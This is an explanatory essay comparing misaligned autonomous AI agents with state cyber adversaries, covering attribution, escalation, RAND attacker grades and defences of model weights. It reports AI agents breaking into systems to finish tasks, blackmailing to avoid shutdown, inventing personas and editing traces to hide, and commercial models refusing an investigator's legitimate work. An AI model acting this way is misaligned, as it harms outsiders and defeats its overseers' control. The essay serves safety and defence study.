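# Misaligned Autonomous AI and State Adversaries: Differences in Threat, Responsibility and Escalation

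## What are the two kinds of risk?

A hospital's computer network can fail because a foreign intelligence service ordered an attack on it, or because an AI agent, working on an unrelated task for a company abroad, broke in to get something it needed for the task. In both cases the hospital loses its records and sends ambulances elsewhere, but in the second case no government or person directed the AI to attack the hospital.

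The hospital's government should respond differently depending on which of the two happened. If a foreign service is responsible, the defenders have to stop its officers, who will probably try another route once they are shut out. A state is to blame, and retaliation or the threat of it might deter that state. If an AI agent did it without a state's orders, someone at the company may be able to end the incident by switching the agent off, and the blame lies somewhere among the people who built, deployed and supervised it. Retaliating against the country where the servers are would then punish a government that ordered nothing, and might start a conflict over a software failure.

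A *state adversary* is a government, or a group acting on its orders, that seeks to harm another state or its companies or to gain an advantage over them. An *autonomous agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) uses a slightly looser definition that allows some human intervention and includes the use of tools. An autonomous agent becomes dangerous when it is also a *misaligned system*, meaning an AI system whose behaviour serves goals other than those its developers or operators intended. A *threat model* is a structured account of who or what may cause harm, with what aims, access, abilities and limits. State adversaries and misaligned systems need separate threat models because their aims and limits are so different.

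Alignment always means alignment to a particular party. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) call a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. If a foreign service sends an AI agent into the hospital and the agent does exactly what the service wants, it is well aligned to the service. The resulting harm is *misuse*, meaning harm that a person or state deliberately uses an AI system to cause. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state group misused AI in this way in the GTG-1002 campaign of 2025.

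*Loss of control* is a situation in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Definitions differ widely in how much control must be lost. Uuk and colleagues apply the term when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, applies it only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that spends an afternoon inside the hospital's network before its operator notices and shuts it down meets the first definition but not the second. Stix and colleagues, whose scheme Uuk and colleagues summarise, deal with such cases better because they grade severity and persistence separately. They call loss of control "strict" only when the harm is both severe and hard to interrupt, and "bounded" when the harm is severe but people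 can end it. The hospital case would be bounded if patients died that afternoon. A misaligned system can also remain under control throughout if its operators have restricted what it can reach.

### How a system comes to pursue the wrong goal

An AI system does not need a will to "pursue" goals or carry out a break-in. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, defines a system as misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. This definition concerns only behaviour, so it applies whether or not anything inside the machine resembles malice or consciousness.

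The most common explanation starts with training. Developers cannot directly train a system to do what they mean, so they reward something they can measure and hope it matches what they want. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, describes a robot arm that was supposed to learn to grasp objects. Human evaluators watched through a camera and rewarded what looked like success. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping and earned the same reward.

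Suppose a company asks an agent to compile emergency waiting times for 40 hospitals and gives it one point for each hospital it fills in. Only 30 of the hospitals publish their figures. An agent that uses only published figures scores 30, while one that also breaks into the other ten hospitals' networks scores 40. The company wanted a lawful survey, but its score counts only filled rows, so it rewards the break-ins. That count is a *proxy goal*, a measurable stand-in for what the company actually cares about.

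Suppose the company sees the problem and subtracts 5 points for every break-in it detects. If it detects each one with probability *p*, a break-in now scores 1 − 5*p* points on average, while leaving the row blank scores zero. Breaking in is still the higher-scoring choice whenever *p* is below 0.2. The penalty therefore discourages only the break-ins that the company is likely enough to detect, and training on this score would reward a system for getting better at avoiding detection. CNAS describes the same pressure in real training, where rewards reinforce any behaviour that scores well, including exploiting loopholes and keeping them hidden.

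An AI system of this sort is an *optimising system*, which searches for the actions that score best on its goal, including actions nobody foresaw. The hospital is relevant to the search only because it holds one of the ten missing numbers, not because the system singles it out as an enemy.

A correct reward does not entirely remove the danger. In a well-known experiment, which both CNAS and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describe, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards during training, so the agent was not forced to learn one rather than the other. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and the agent would have passed every test in which the coin stayed in its usual place.

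Another argument, which depends less on mistakes in the reward, is that some things help with almost any goal. For example, an agent filling in a table can't continue if it is switched off, and it can fill in more rows if it has an administrator's password. Many theorists therefore infer that a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference, whatever its final goal. Uuk and colleagues call this the instrumental convergence thesis ("instrumental" because the access is a means to the goal). It would explain how compiling a table of waiting times could lead to an intrusion that looks to the hospital like the work of a determined enemy.

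There is some evidence that real systems behave like this, mostly from staged tests. In an experiment by the AI developer Anthropic, which CSIS recounts, a model in a simulated company read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Critics have called such scenarios unrealistic, and CNAS grants that the misbehaviour had until then been worse in experiments than in deployed systems. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies of eight properties that would contribute to loss of control, including self-preservation, reward hacking (scoring well by unintended shortcuts, as the robot arm did) and strategic deception. They judged the overall case "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious flaws, not that the risk is small. No study scored well on whether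 its findings would carry over to real deployment.

That verdict is somewhat dated, since it covers systems available up to mid-2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which judges that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, uses evidence from before December 2025. That evidence predates the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Even so, the hospital case does not require an AI system with lasting hostility to people. CSIS places misaligned behaviour on a spectrum from ordinary errors to persistent malign objectives, which nobody had demonstrated in deployed models. A system in the middle of the spectrum, which exploits loopholes or does harm because that advances an assigned or learned objective, could take a hospital offline.

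### Sorting risks by cause

Most discussions of AI risk sort harms by cause, and most start by distinguishing accidents from misuse. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described accident risks as harms from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, and misuse risks as harms from people using AI unethically, most clearly with malice. By this division, the harm from the misaligned agent in the hospital counts as an accident, and the foreign service's attack counts as misuse if it used AI. A service that broke in with conventional tools would do the same damage, but such schemes would not cover it because they classify only risks from AI.

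Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories, misuse and accident, cover only the last step in a chain of causes. They added *structural risk*, where technology changes the environment and incentives in which people make decisions, so that harm can follow even if nobody misuses anything and every machine works as designed. Their historical example is the European railway system before 1914. On one prominent but disputed interpretation, its interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. To identify structural risk, they propose asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. A less malicious user would prevent misuse and a more careful engineer would prevent an accident, but changing one person's behaviour would leave a structural risk largely unchanged.

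Many real cases involve more than one kind of risk. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe relate, that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The death was an accident, but career and market pressure contributed to it. According to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, structural risk overlaps with accident and misuse in this way, and attempts to separate it from them leave vague boundaries.

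Negligence is similarly hard to classify. Suppose the company had read warnings about its agent and released it anyway. Nobody intended the break-in, yet "accident" sounds too forgiving. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the LessWrong forum, one commenter placed negligent but unintended catastrophes between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought "accident" does carry blame when a company has put a product on the market, because people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

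The accident category is also very wide. In 1991 a timing error in the software of a Patriot missile battery let an incoming Scud through, and 28 American soldiers died. CNAS cites this as a failure of reliability rather than misalignment, because the battery was not competently working towards some other objective. The agent in the hospital, by contrast, succeeds at the wrong task. The word "accident" unfortunately covers both cases, although an investigator would look for different things in each.

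A finer grid comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the public page of a database which holds more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. It sorts each risk along three axes:

- *Entity*: whether the risk is due to a decision or action by an AI system, by humans, or by something else or something ambiguous.
- *Intent*: whether the outcome was an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
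- *Timing*: whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

The foreign service is easy to classify as human, intentional and post-deployment. The misaligned agent is harder to classify. Its entity is AI, but whether the break-in was intentional depends on whose expectation counts, which the definition does not specify. Nobody at the company expected it, but if the goal in question is the agent's own, the break-in was a planned step towards filling the table, and "intentional" fits. Timing is also unclear, since the fault may enter during training and do its damage after release, or the agent may reach a real hospital during an internal test, before the company has deployed anything. The Initiative also sorts risks by subject, with cyberattacks and weapons under malicious actors, and AI pursuing its own goals under system safety and failures. A neighbouring entry, for AI with dangerous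 capabilities, allows for both malicious people and misaligned systems. That seems right, because entering the hospital takes the same skill whoever or whatever supplies the goal.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has three categories of risk. Malicious use means using a system to cause harm intentionally, malfunction means a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended, and systemic risks come from widespread deployment across society and the economy, such as lost jobs. The foreign service's AI attack belongs under malicious use and the misaligned agent under malfunctions. But the malfunctions chapter is divided into reliability problems, such as fabricated facts and flawed code, and loss of control in the severe sense given above. An agent that breaks into a hospital and is then shut down by its operator is more serious than a reliability problem but much less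 serious than an irrecoverable loss of control. The Report's discussion of loss of control also includes AI systems that someone deliberately designs or instructs to undermine human control. If that person means to cause harm, this is malicious use under the Report's glossary definition. But the Report names other possible motives, such as a belief that people ought to have less control over AI, and those cases don't fit well under either malicious use or malfunctions.

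Some risk classifications leave out part of this comparison. The World Internet Conference separates misuse and criminal risks from catastrophic risks, in which it includes loss of control, but it excludes military applications. Its classification therefore covers a misaligned agent but not a foreign military's cyber unit.

These schemes all sort risks by cause. They aren't exactly wrong, but they are hard to apply in the hospital on the first morning, when nobody knows the cause.

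### Attribution and escalation

Finding the cause is called attribution, but people use that word for at least three different things. *Technical attribution* is finding out from evidence which machine, person, group or AI system carried out an act. For the hospital, this may mean tracing the intrusion to a rented server, then to an account, then to an agent running under that account, and finally to the agent's instructions. *Legal attribution* is treating an act as the act of a state under legal rules. It relies on facts from the technical work, but even if investigators proved that a company's agent did the damage from servers in a particular country, the act would not count as that country's unless a legal rule connected the two. *Political attribution* is a government's decision to name, publicly or privately, whom it holds responsible.

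Identifying an attacker, publicly accusing it and proving the case to a legal standard do not always go together. A government may know who carried out an attack and keep quiet to protect its sources, or it may accuse a rival on evidence that would not satisfy a court. A minister who announces that a hospital attack "has been attributed" could mean any of the three.

The answer matters because of *escalation*, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Escalation is *deliberate* if somebody chooses it, as when the foreign service shuts down the hospital to raise the stakes in a dispute. It is *inadvertent* if a government means to carry out an act but the other side sees it as more hostile than intended. For example, the service might enter the network only to copy records, but the hospital's government mistakes this for preparation for an attack and retaliates. Escalation is *accidental*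 if the act was not intended, as when a military's own agent strays into the hospital against its instructions. A private company's agent can also start an escalation if the victim mistakes it for a state's, even though no government has acted.

One episode can involve more than one kind of risk. The agent's break-in is an accident, but the government that retaliates does so on purpose, and may believe it is answering a deliberate attack. Structural pressure makes mistaken retaliation more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted the worry that AI would help cyberattackers more than defenders, increasing the pressure on states to enter each other's networks pre-emptively and to escalate quickly in a crisis. A government under that pressure has less time to find out whether anyone ordered the break-in.

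## How does a misaligned system differ from a state as a threat?

The hospital and the company that runs the agent both have to prepare their defences before anyone knows whether an intruder will be a misaligned system or a state. They need to know what each kind of intruder starts with, what holds it back and what makes it stop. The two differ in nearly all of these respects.

| | State adversary | Misaligned system |
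|---|---|---|
| Origin of the aim | A government chooses it and gives orders | It grows out of training or out of the task; nobody orders the act |
| Starting access | Usually outside, and has to get in | Inside its operator's systems, with permissions |
| Resources | Money, staff, spies, physical force, years of preparation | Skill, speed, and the tools and computing power that its operator supplies |
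| Restraint | Fear of exposure and retaliation; reluctance to waste good tools | Training, the rules it still has in view, and technical limits |
| Number of actors | Several units under one command | Possibly thousands of copies with the same flaws and no commander |
| Concealment | Planned from the start | Sometimes absent, sometimes adopted midway as a means to finish the task |
| Response to being caught | Denies, withdraws, returns by another route | May stop, carry on or cover its tracks |
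| What ends it | Success, or a government's decision | A finished task, an exhausted budget, giving up, or shutdown |

### Aim and starting access

A state chooses its target before the operation begins. Someone in government decides that the hospital's records are worth having, assigns the job to a service, and can later cancel it. Nobody makes such a decision before the misaligned agent's break-in, because the agent targets the hospital only once it reaches an empty row in its table of waiting times. The security technologist Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such acts "genie behavior". The genie of folk tales likewise grants a wish exactly as worded, and people regret the wording.

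A defender can roughly predict a state's targets from what the state would gain. A small rural hospital might reasonably think that it is of little interest to foreign spies. It can't reason this way about a misaligned agent, because an agent compiling a table of hospital waiting times needs its figures as much as any other hospital's.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that every AI in a system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. The paper borrows a method from safety-critical engineering that treats an accident as a failure to keep a whole system within safe limits, rather than as the failure of one part. A security team that looks for an attacker or a faulty component in such a case may find neither, because the problem was a missing limit.

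A state usually has to break in first. Its officers might steal a password, tamper with a supplier's product or bribe an employee, and each attempt gives the defender a chance to notice. A company that deploys an AI agent gives it access from the start, because the agent can't work without it. If the agent is misaligned, it is already inside the company's outer defences. This difference matters most to the organisation that runs the agent. For another target, such as a hospital, both the state and the agent start outside.

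### RAND's grades of attacker

How much a defender needs to spend depends on who is coming. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, graded attackers in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on how AI companies could prevent the theft of their models. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring. After interviewing 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies, RAND defined five grades of "operational capacity" (OC):

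- OC1: amateurs, along with more experienced hackers who attack at random.
- OC2: professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort.
- OC3: crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- OC4: the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, including many intelligence agencies, which can mount more than 100 of them a year.
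- OC5: the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions.

The scale grades operations rather than countries, so the same intelligence service can run routine operations at OC4 and reach OC5 when its government gives an operation high enough priority. RAND matched each grade with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that would probably stop operations of that grade.

Attackers in the top grades have more ways to attack and far more money, as well as better hackers. RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to extortion, armed break-ins and military takeover. It judged eight of them probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The US Department of Defense alone budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. A state can also cheaply reuse tools it has already paid for, so defenders who estimate the cost of an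 attack from scratch will overestimate how well that cost protects them.

RAND's two highest grades, OC4 and OC5, are less certain than the others. Its experts largely agreed about what weak attackers could do but disagreed much more about these two grades. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-grade state attacks they knew of had never become public. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless kept all five grades when it extended the framework from model weights to the know-how behind AI systems, which can leak in a conversation.

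A misaligned model does not fit anywhere on RAND's scale, because each grade includes all the abilities of the grades below it. A misaligned model in a laboratory has an insider's access, which belongs at OC3, and may have hacking skills well above that grade. But it has no buildings or soldiers, and it runs on computers that belong to the organisation it is acting against. A defender would do better to rate its access, skill and physical reach separately.

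### The model as an insider

A model that an organisation has already let in is more like an employee than an intruder. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should treat misaligned models as insider risks. The paper, written for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reduces the concept to two elements: authorised access, and actions that can damage national security. Malice is unnecessary, because the US government's definition covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". A model meets the first condition as soon as an agency installs it on a classified network, and the second if it leaks or sabotages something, for whatever reason.

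Cases of human insiders show how much damage access makes possible. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, passed counterintelligence secrets to a hostile state, and Terry Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco, locked the city out of parts of its own network. Both men already had the access they needed. Models increasingly have comparable access. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform has reached 1.3 million users, and models now run on some of its classified networks. Yet most US rules on insiders apply to "a person" or to "personnel", so an agency could follow all of those rules without ever checking its models.

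Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. This seems right about access and possible damage, but it goes too far as a guide to prevention, because much of what organisations do about human insiders depends on those insiders being human.

Security officers look for signs of motive, such as debts, grievances and unexplained foreign contacts, because these often come before a betrayal. A misaligned model has none of them. Pistillo and colleagues could fairly reply that insider risk never required a bad motive, and that the closest human counterpart is a careless employee or one who sincerely believes that a leak is justified. Even so, a large part of the usual warning system would not detect such a model.

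Models are harder to vet than people in some ways and easier in others. The US government checks people against a common set of guidelines and then keeps checking them, relying on a life history that a model doesn't have. But before giving a model any access, an agency can present it with thousands of staged opportunities to misbehave, which no employee would tolerate, and what it learns about one copy applies largely to the others. However, each new version needs fresh tests, and a model that can recognise a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

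A human insider thinking of selling secrets has to consider prison. The memo proposes containing a misbehaving model, revoking its permissions and reviewing the case. These steps would stop the model, but there is little reason to assume that the prospect of them would deter it as prison deters a person.

### What holds each one back

States often refrain from attacks they could carry out. When RAND's experts scored the feasibility of each method of theft, they had to consider both whether an attacker could use it and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the cost and risk. A government may hold back because exposure would embarrass it, or because a secret tool loses much of its value once defenders have seen it. These reasons for restraint have no obvious counterpart in an AI agent working on a task such as compiling waiting times.

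*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, tested what restrains an agent. An agent on a long job accumulates more history than it can process at once, so the software around it periodically replaces the history with a summary. The summary can easily keep the goal but omit the prohibitions. In one scenario, an agent had to prepare to roll a failing service back to an earlier version, then wait for a manager's approval. The summary left out the approval requirement, and the agent went ahead without approval.

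The researchers varied three things independently. They put the agent under time pressure or did not, kept its rules in view or dropped them from the summary, and gave it an opportunity to take an unauthorised action or did not. A permitted way to do the job always remained. They counted as loss of control any unauthorised action that had an observable effect before anything blocked it, which is a much broader use of the term than the *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes. Five models performed 1,200 simulated runs in six kinds of work, with these rates of loss of control:

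| | No unauthorised action available | Unauthorised action available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in view | 0% | 9.33% |
| Rules dropped | 0% | 55% |

The two zeros are less informative than they look because an agent can't take an unauthorised action when none is available, so the useful comparison is between 9.33% and 55%. Time pressure had a much smaller effect, adding 3.2 percentage points overall, but it added 11.4 points where the rules were missing and the opportunity was present.

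Ying and colleagues then tested ten new kinds of work that combined pressure, missing rules and an available unauthorised action, and 62% of 250 runs ended in a violation. When they restored only the rules, the rate fell to zero. Shortening the history did not cause violations by itself. In four of these kinds of work, a summary that kept the rules led to no violations, while one that omitted them led to violations in 87% of runs.

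Most of these agents therefore resemble a contractor who is missing a page of instructions, and that part of the problem is easy to fix. But in 28 of 300 runs in the first experiment, agents broke rules they could see, which is closer to what people fear from misalignment. The later finding of zero violations does not cancel out these cases, because it came from different kinds of work. Even if the true violation rate were 1%, 250 independent runs would produce no violations about one time in twelve.

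Foreign intelligence officers, by contrast, know that they have no permission to enter the hospital's network, and reminding them would not stop them.

An agent's behaviour is also only half of the explanation for an incident. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, splits the chance of an out-of-scope effect at each attempt into two factors:

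*e* = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is the chance that the agent tries something outside its permitted scope, and *b* is the chance that such an attempt succeeds in the agent's surroundings. In one study that Bouke cites, a model tried prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, which puts *b* at roughly half. Developers mostly influence *a* through training and instructions, while operators mostly influence *b* through permissions and isolation. Halving either *a* or *b* halves *e*. Bouke acknowledges that the two are not fully separate, since an agent's attempts depend partly on the opportunities in its surroundings.

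A hospital that faces a state can also lower *b* by closing the routes into its network. It cannot influence how foreign officers are trained or instructed, so it can only try to lower *a* by making the attempt less attractive.

Bouke applied this scheme to 22 documented incidents from January 2025 to September 2026. In 20 of them the environment allowed an effect outside the agent's scope, and in 19 an open route to the internet contributed. According to thirteen reports, the agent carried on rather than stopping or asking for help. At least six incidents involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its permitted scope. Organisations write incident reports mainly when something has happened, so attempts that the environment blocked rarely enter the record. Although weak containment was usually present in these incidents, the reports therefore can't show how often containment works.

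The clearest recent case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

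Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. This suggests that the models differ in disposition, although the nine runs weren't independent, since most of the activity belonged to one connected effort.

The test conditions also contributed. AISI had left internet access open on purpose and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. An error in some prompts led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, though it also overstepped in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training. Much as in the Tencent experiment, the agents were able to do something that was against the rules, but the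 rule had not been stated.

### One command or many copies

A state's hacking units answer to one command, so the government can order them all to attack a hospital together or call them all off. Because the units have different people and tools, they won't necessarily make the same mistakes.

Copies of a model have no commander, but they share the same weights and therefore the same flaws. Suppose a company runs 100 copies of an agent, each with a 1% chance of breaking into a hospital. If the copies fail independently, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If they all fail under exactly the same conditions, the chance is only 1%, but all 100 agents would break in at once. The average number of break-ins is one in both cases, but a hospital that has prepared for the occasional stray agent may be helpless against 100 at the same time.

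Real deployments probably fall between the two. Bouke warns against assuming that runs are independent, because a common model, a shared environment or equally difficult tasks can link them. Agents can also create links themselves. Seven of the 22 incidents involved several agents, and each time they communicated through a channel nobody had intended for that purpose. The largest, the intrusion into Hugging Face, involved about 700 agents. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

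Shared flaws do give the developer one advantage, because a correction to the model reaches every copy the developer runs. When a hospital defeats one of a state's units, the others are unaffected.

### Concealment, discovery and stopping

States hide their operations from the beginning. According to RAND, most advanced persistent threats (well-resourced attackers who stay in a network) go undiscovered for years.

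A misaligned agent may conceal its actions only when the task seems to need it. AISI never instructed its agents to deceive anyone, but the agent behind the malicious code invented several people to vouch for it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. It also used an anonymity network, which set off AISI's alarm.

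Other agents, by contrast, have stopped or tried to stop on finding that they had gone too far. A foreign service would not break off an attack on a hospital because it learned that the hospital was real. In the incidents that Bouke reviewed, Google's Gemini stopped all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the targets were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, failed because of a configuration error, and tried seven more times.

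The defender's options after discovery also differ. AISI controlled the computers the agents ran on, so it ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert. If the hospital discovers a state's officers, it can remove them from its network, but it can't shut down the service that sent them. The hospital is in a similar position with an agent from an unknown company until it finds the operator. Even after a shutdown, some things remain, such as the accounts that later agents reused in AISI's exercise.

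An agent can also stop by itself, and Bouke's model shows why that matters so much. Return to the survey of waiting times, which the agent has no lawful way to finish. Suppose that each attempt carries a 1% chance of a break-in, and that these chances stay constant. If the agent never gives up and nobody intervenes, a break-in is certain eventually. Let *g* be the chance at each attempt that the agent gives up safely, and *d* the chance that a monitor shuts it down. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the run ends in a break-in is then:

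*e* / (*e* + *g* + *d*)

With a 4% chance of giving up and no monitor, this is 20%. A monitor with a 5% chance of ending the run at each attempt lowers it to 10%. Limiting the number of attempts lowers it further.

Agents appear to cheat less when they have an acceptable alternative to completing a task. Bouke cites a test with impossible programming tasks in which GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time when it could refer the task to a human. Similarly, a company could let the agent working on its survey mark a row as "not published" without losing points.

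### What tests show about deployed systems

AISI's agents overstepped in about 8% of runs, but that figure is not a reliable estimate for the agents that companies use every day, because AISI tested configurations that the public cannot buy, in an exercise that called for hacking. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Only one of Bouke's 22 incidents occurred in deployment, when an agent deleted a company's production database in July 2025.

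This offers only some comfort, because laboratories watch their own tests more closely than most companies watch their agents, and even laboratories miss things. One incident in Bouke's review involved an Australian government statistics portal. It happened on 18 June 2026, and the developer didn't detect it until 11 August. An ordinary business might never have noticed. It also makes little difference to the owners of an affected system whether the agent that reached it was being tested or was already on sale.

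More realistic experiments would help, but there is a limit to how realistic they can responsibly be. Uuk and colleagues suggest that for the most dangerous properties, such as autonomous replication, no responsible study may be able to reproduce real conditions closely enough. AISI's exercise came unusually close because the agent's actions reached real people, which was also what went wrong. Even so, AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

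Tests are better evidence of what a system can do, and of which changes affect its behavior, than of how often something will happen. The drop from 62% to zero when Ying and colleagues restored the rules is probably a better guide to deployed agents than either figure alone, although it too comes from a simulation. Evidence about states, by contrast, comes from real attacks, but only those that someone discovered and disclosed.

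### Protecting one laboratory's weights

Suppose a state wants to steal the weights of a laboratory's best model, a two-terabyte file, so that it can run the model. Inside the laboratory, an agent built on the same model is improving the training software, and it would make more progress if a copy of it could run on an outside server with more computing power. A running model can't automatically read the file containing its weights, but this agent's work gives it access to the servers where the file is stored.

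Some defences work against both misaligned systems and states. RAND recommends keeping only a few copies of the weights, in central places. For SL4, it adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, which works equally well whoever is copying the file. Stealing two terabytes would take under six hours at 100 megabytes a second, but 23 days at one megabyte a second, long enough to give the laboratory a reasonable chance of noticing.

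| Defence | Against the state | Against the misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Few, central copies of the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware limit on outgoing data | Yes | Yes |
| Two approvals for sensitive access | Yes | Yes, if people give them |
| Automatic alerts and tamper-resistant logs | Yes | Yes, if the agent cannot alter them |
| Decoy files that raise an alarm | Yes | Yes |
| Guards, and shielding against signals that equipment leaks | Yes | Hardly |
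| Background checks on staff | Yes | Hardly |
| Rules that survive every summary of the agent's history | No | Yes |
| Achievable tasks, a working way to give up, and a limit on attempts | No | Yes |
| Staged tests of the model's conduct | No | Yes |

Requiring two approvals for access to a model's weights protects them from a state that has bribed one employee. The same defence can fail against a misaligned system if the laboratory lets two agents built on the same model approve each other's requests, because whatever flaw led the first to ask may also lead the second to agree. At least one approval should come from a person, and preferably both.

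Measures that protect against both threats are the sensible place to start. RAND designed SL3 to deal with human insiders as well as outside criminals, so a laboratory that reaches it already has many of the defences it needs against a misaligned agent, provided that it applies its insider rules to software. Above that level, much of the extra spending on guards and shielding protects only against states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting know-how at the top two levels could require isolated facilities, restrictions on researchers' travel, and perhaps government help. The measures specific to the agent mostly cost less, and shielding cannot replace them.

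Defending against a state and defending against a misaligned AI conflict in one respect. A laboratory that fears a state will want to monitor its network constantly, and AI agents are an obvious way to do so. But these agents need wide access to the network and the logs, which the laboratory should keep from a misaligned agent. The laboratory can limit the danger by using a different model for monitoring, letting that model raise alarms but not change anything, and keeping a copy of the logs that no agent can alter.

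## Can investigators tell a misaligned agent from a state operation?

Investigators can often work out what an intruder did from traces such as log entries, stolen passwords and the addresses of the computers the intruder used. Finding out whether a government ordered the intrusion is much harder. A foreign intelligence service's agent and a company's misaligned agent may run on the same model, use the same tools and move through the network in the same way. The main difference is their instructions, which are stored on computers the victim does not control.

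Investigators have faced this problem in at least three cases. In 2025 Anthropic caught a group using its model for spying, and believed the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. In July 2026 Hugging Face knew within days that an AI agent had broken in, but not whose agent it was. And when large numbers of strange software packages appeared in the RubyGems library in May 2026, four months passed before anyone publicly connected them with an AI developer's agents.

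### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic, whose model the attackers were using, detected the spying campaign in mid-September 2025. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company spent ten days tracing the campaign's extent, closed the accounts involved and notified affected organisations. The attackers, whom Anthropic named GTG-1002, had gone after about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and had got into a handful. Anthropic said little about what the victims had noticed.

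Anthropic estimated that its model, Claude, did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. People entered the targets and approved the step from exploring a network to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to take. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human operator for 5 to 20 minutes. That brief human involvement is most of what makes this a deliberate operation, because people chose the victims in advance and decided which information was worth keeping. Claude also sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value, and Anthropic saw signs that the group later handed its access to other teams.

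The evidence of automation is fairly good because, at the busiest times, Claude carried out several operations per second, which nobody could do by hand. But the speed doesn't indicate the operators' nationality, and Anthropic stated the Chinese connection without giving its evidence.

Some security specialists doubted the account when it appeared. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group did not believe that attackers could get such steady cooperation from models that often refuse or fail other users. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, thought the attackers had invented nothing. He also criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other defenders could check.

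Anthropic had partly conceded Tentler's point. It reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results carefully. Anthropic could also see only what happened inside Claude, so its records would miss any checking that people did elsewhere. The human share of the work may therefore have been larger than its estimate of 10 to 20%.

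Even if people did half the work in the GTG-1002 campaign, it would still be deliberate. The missing evidence of a link to China matters more. Outsiders can tell the campaign from the actions of a misaligned agent, but without that evidence they have to rely on Anthropic's claim that the people behind it worked for the Chinese government rather than for another government or for themselves.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

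Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and passwords over a weekend. The company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort alarms, had flagged the intrusion. The company's analysts then used AI to go through over 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried first refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. The analysts had to switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

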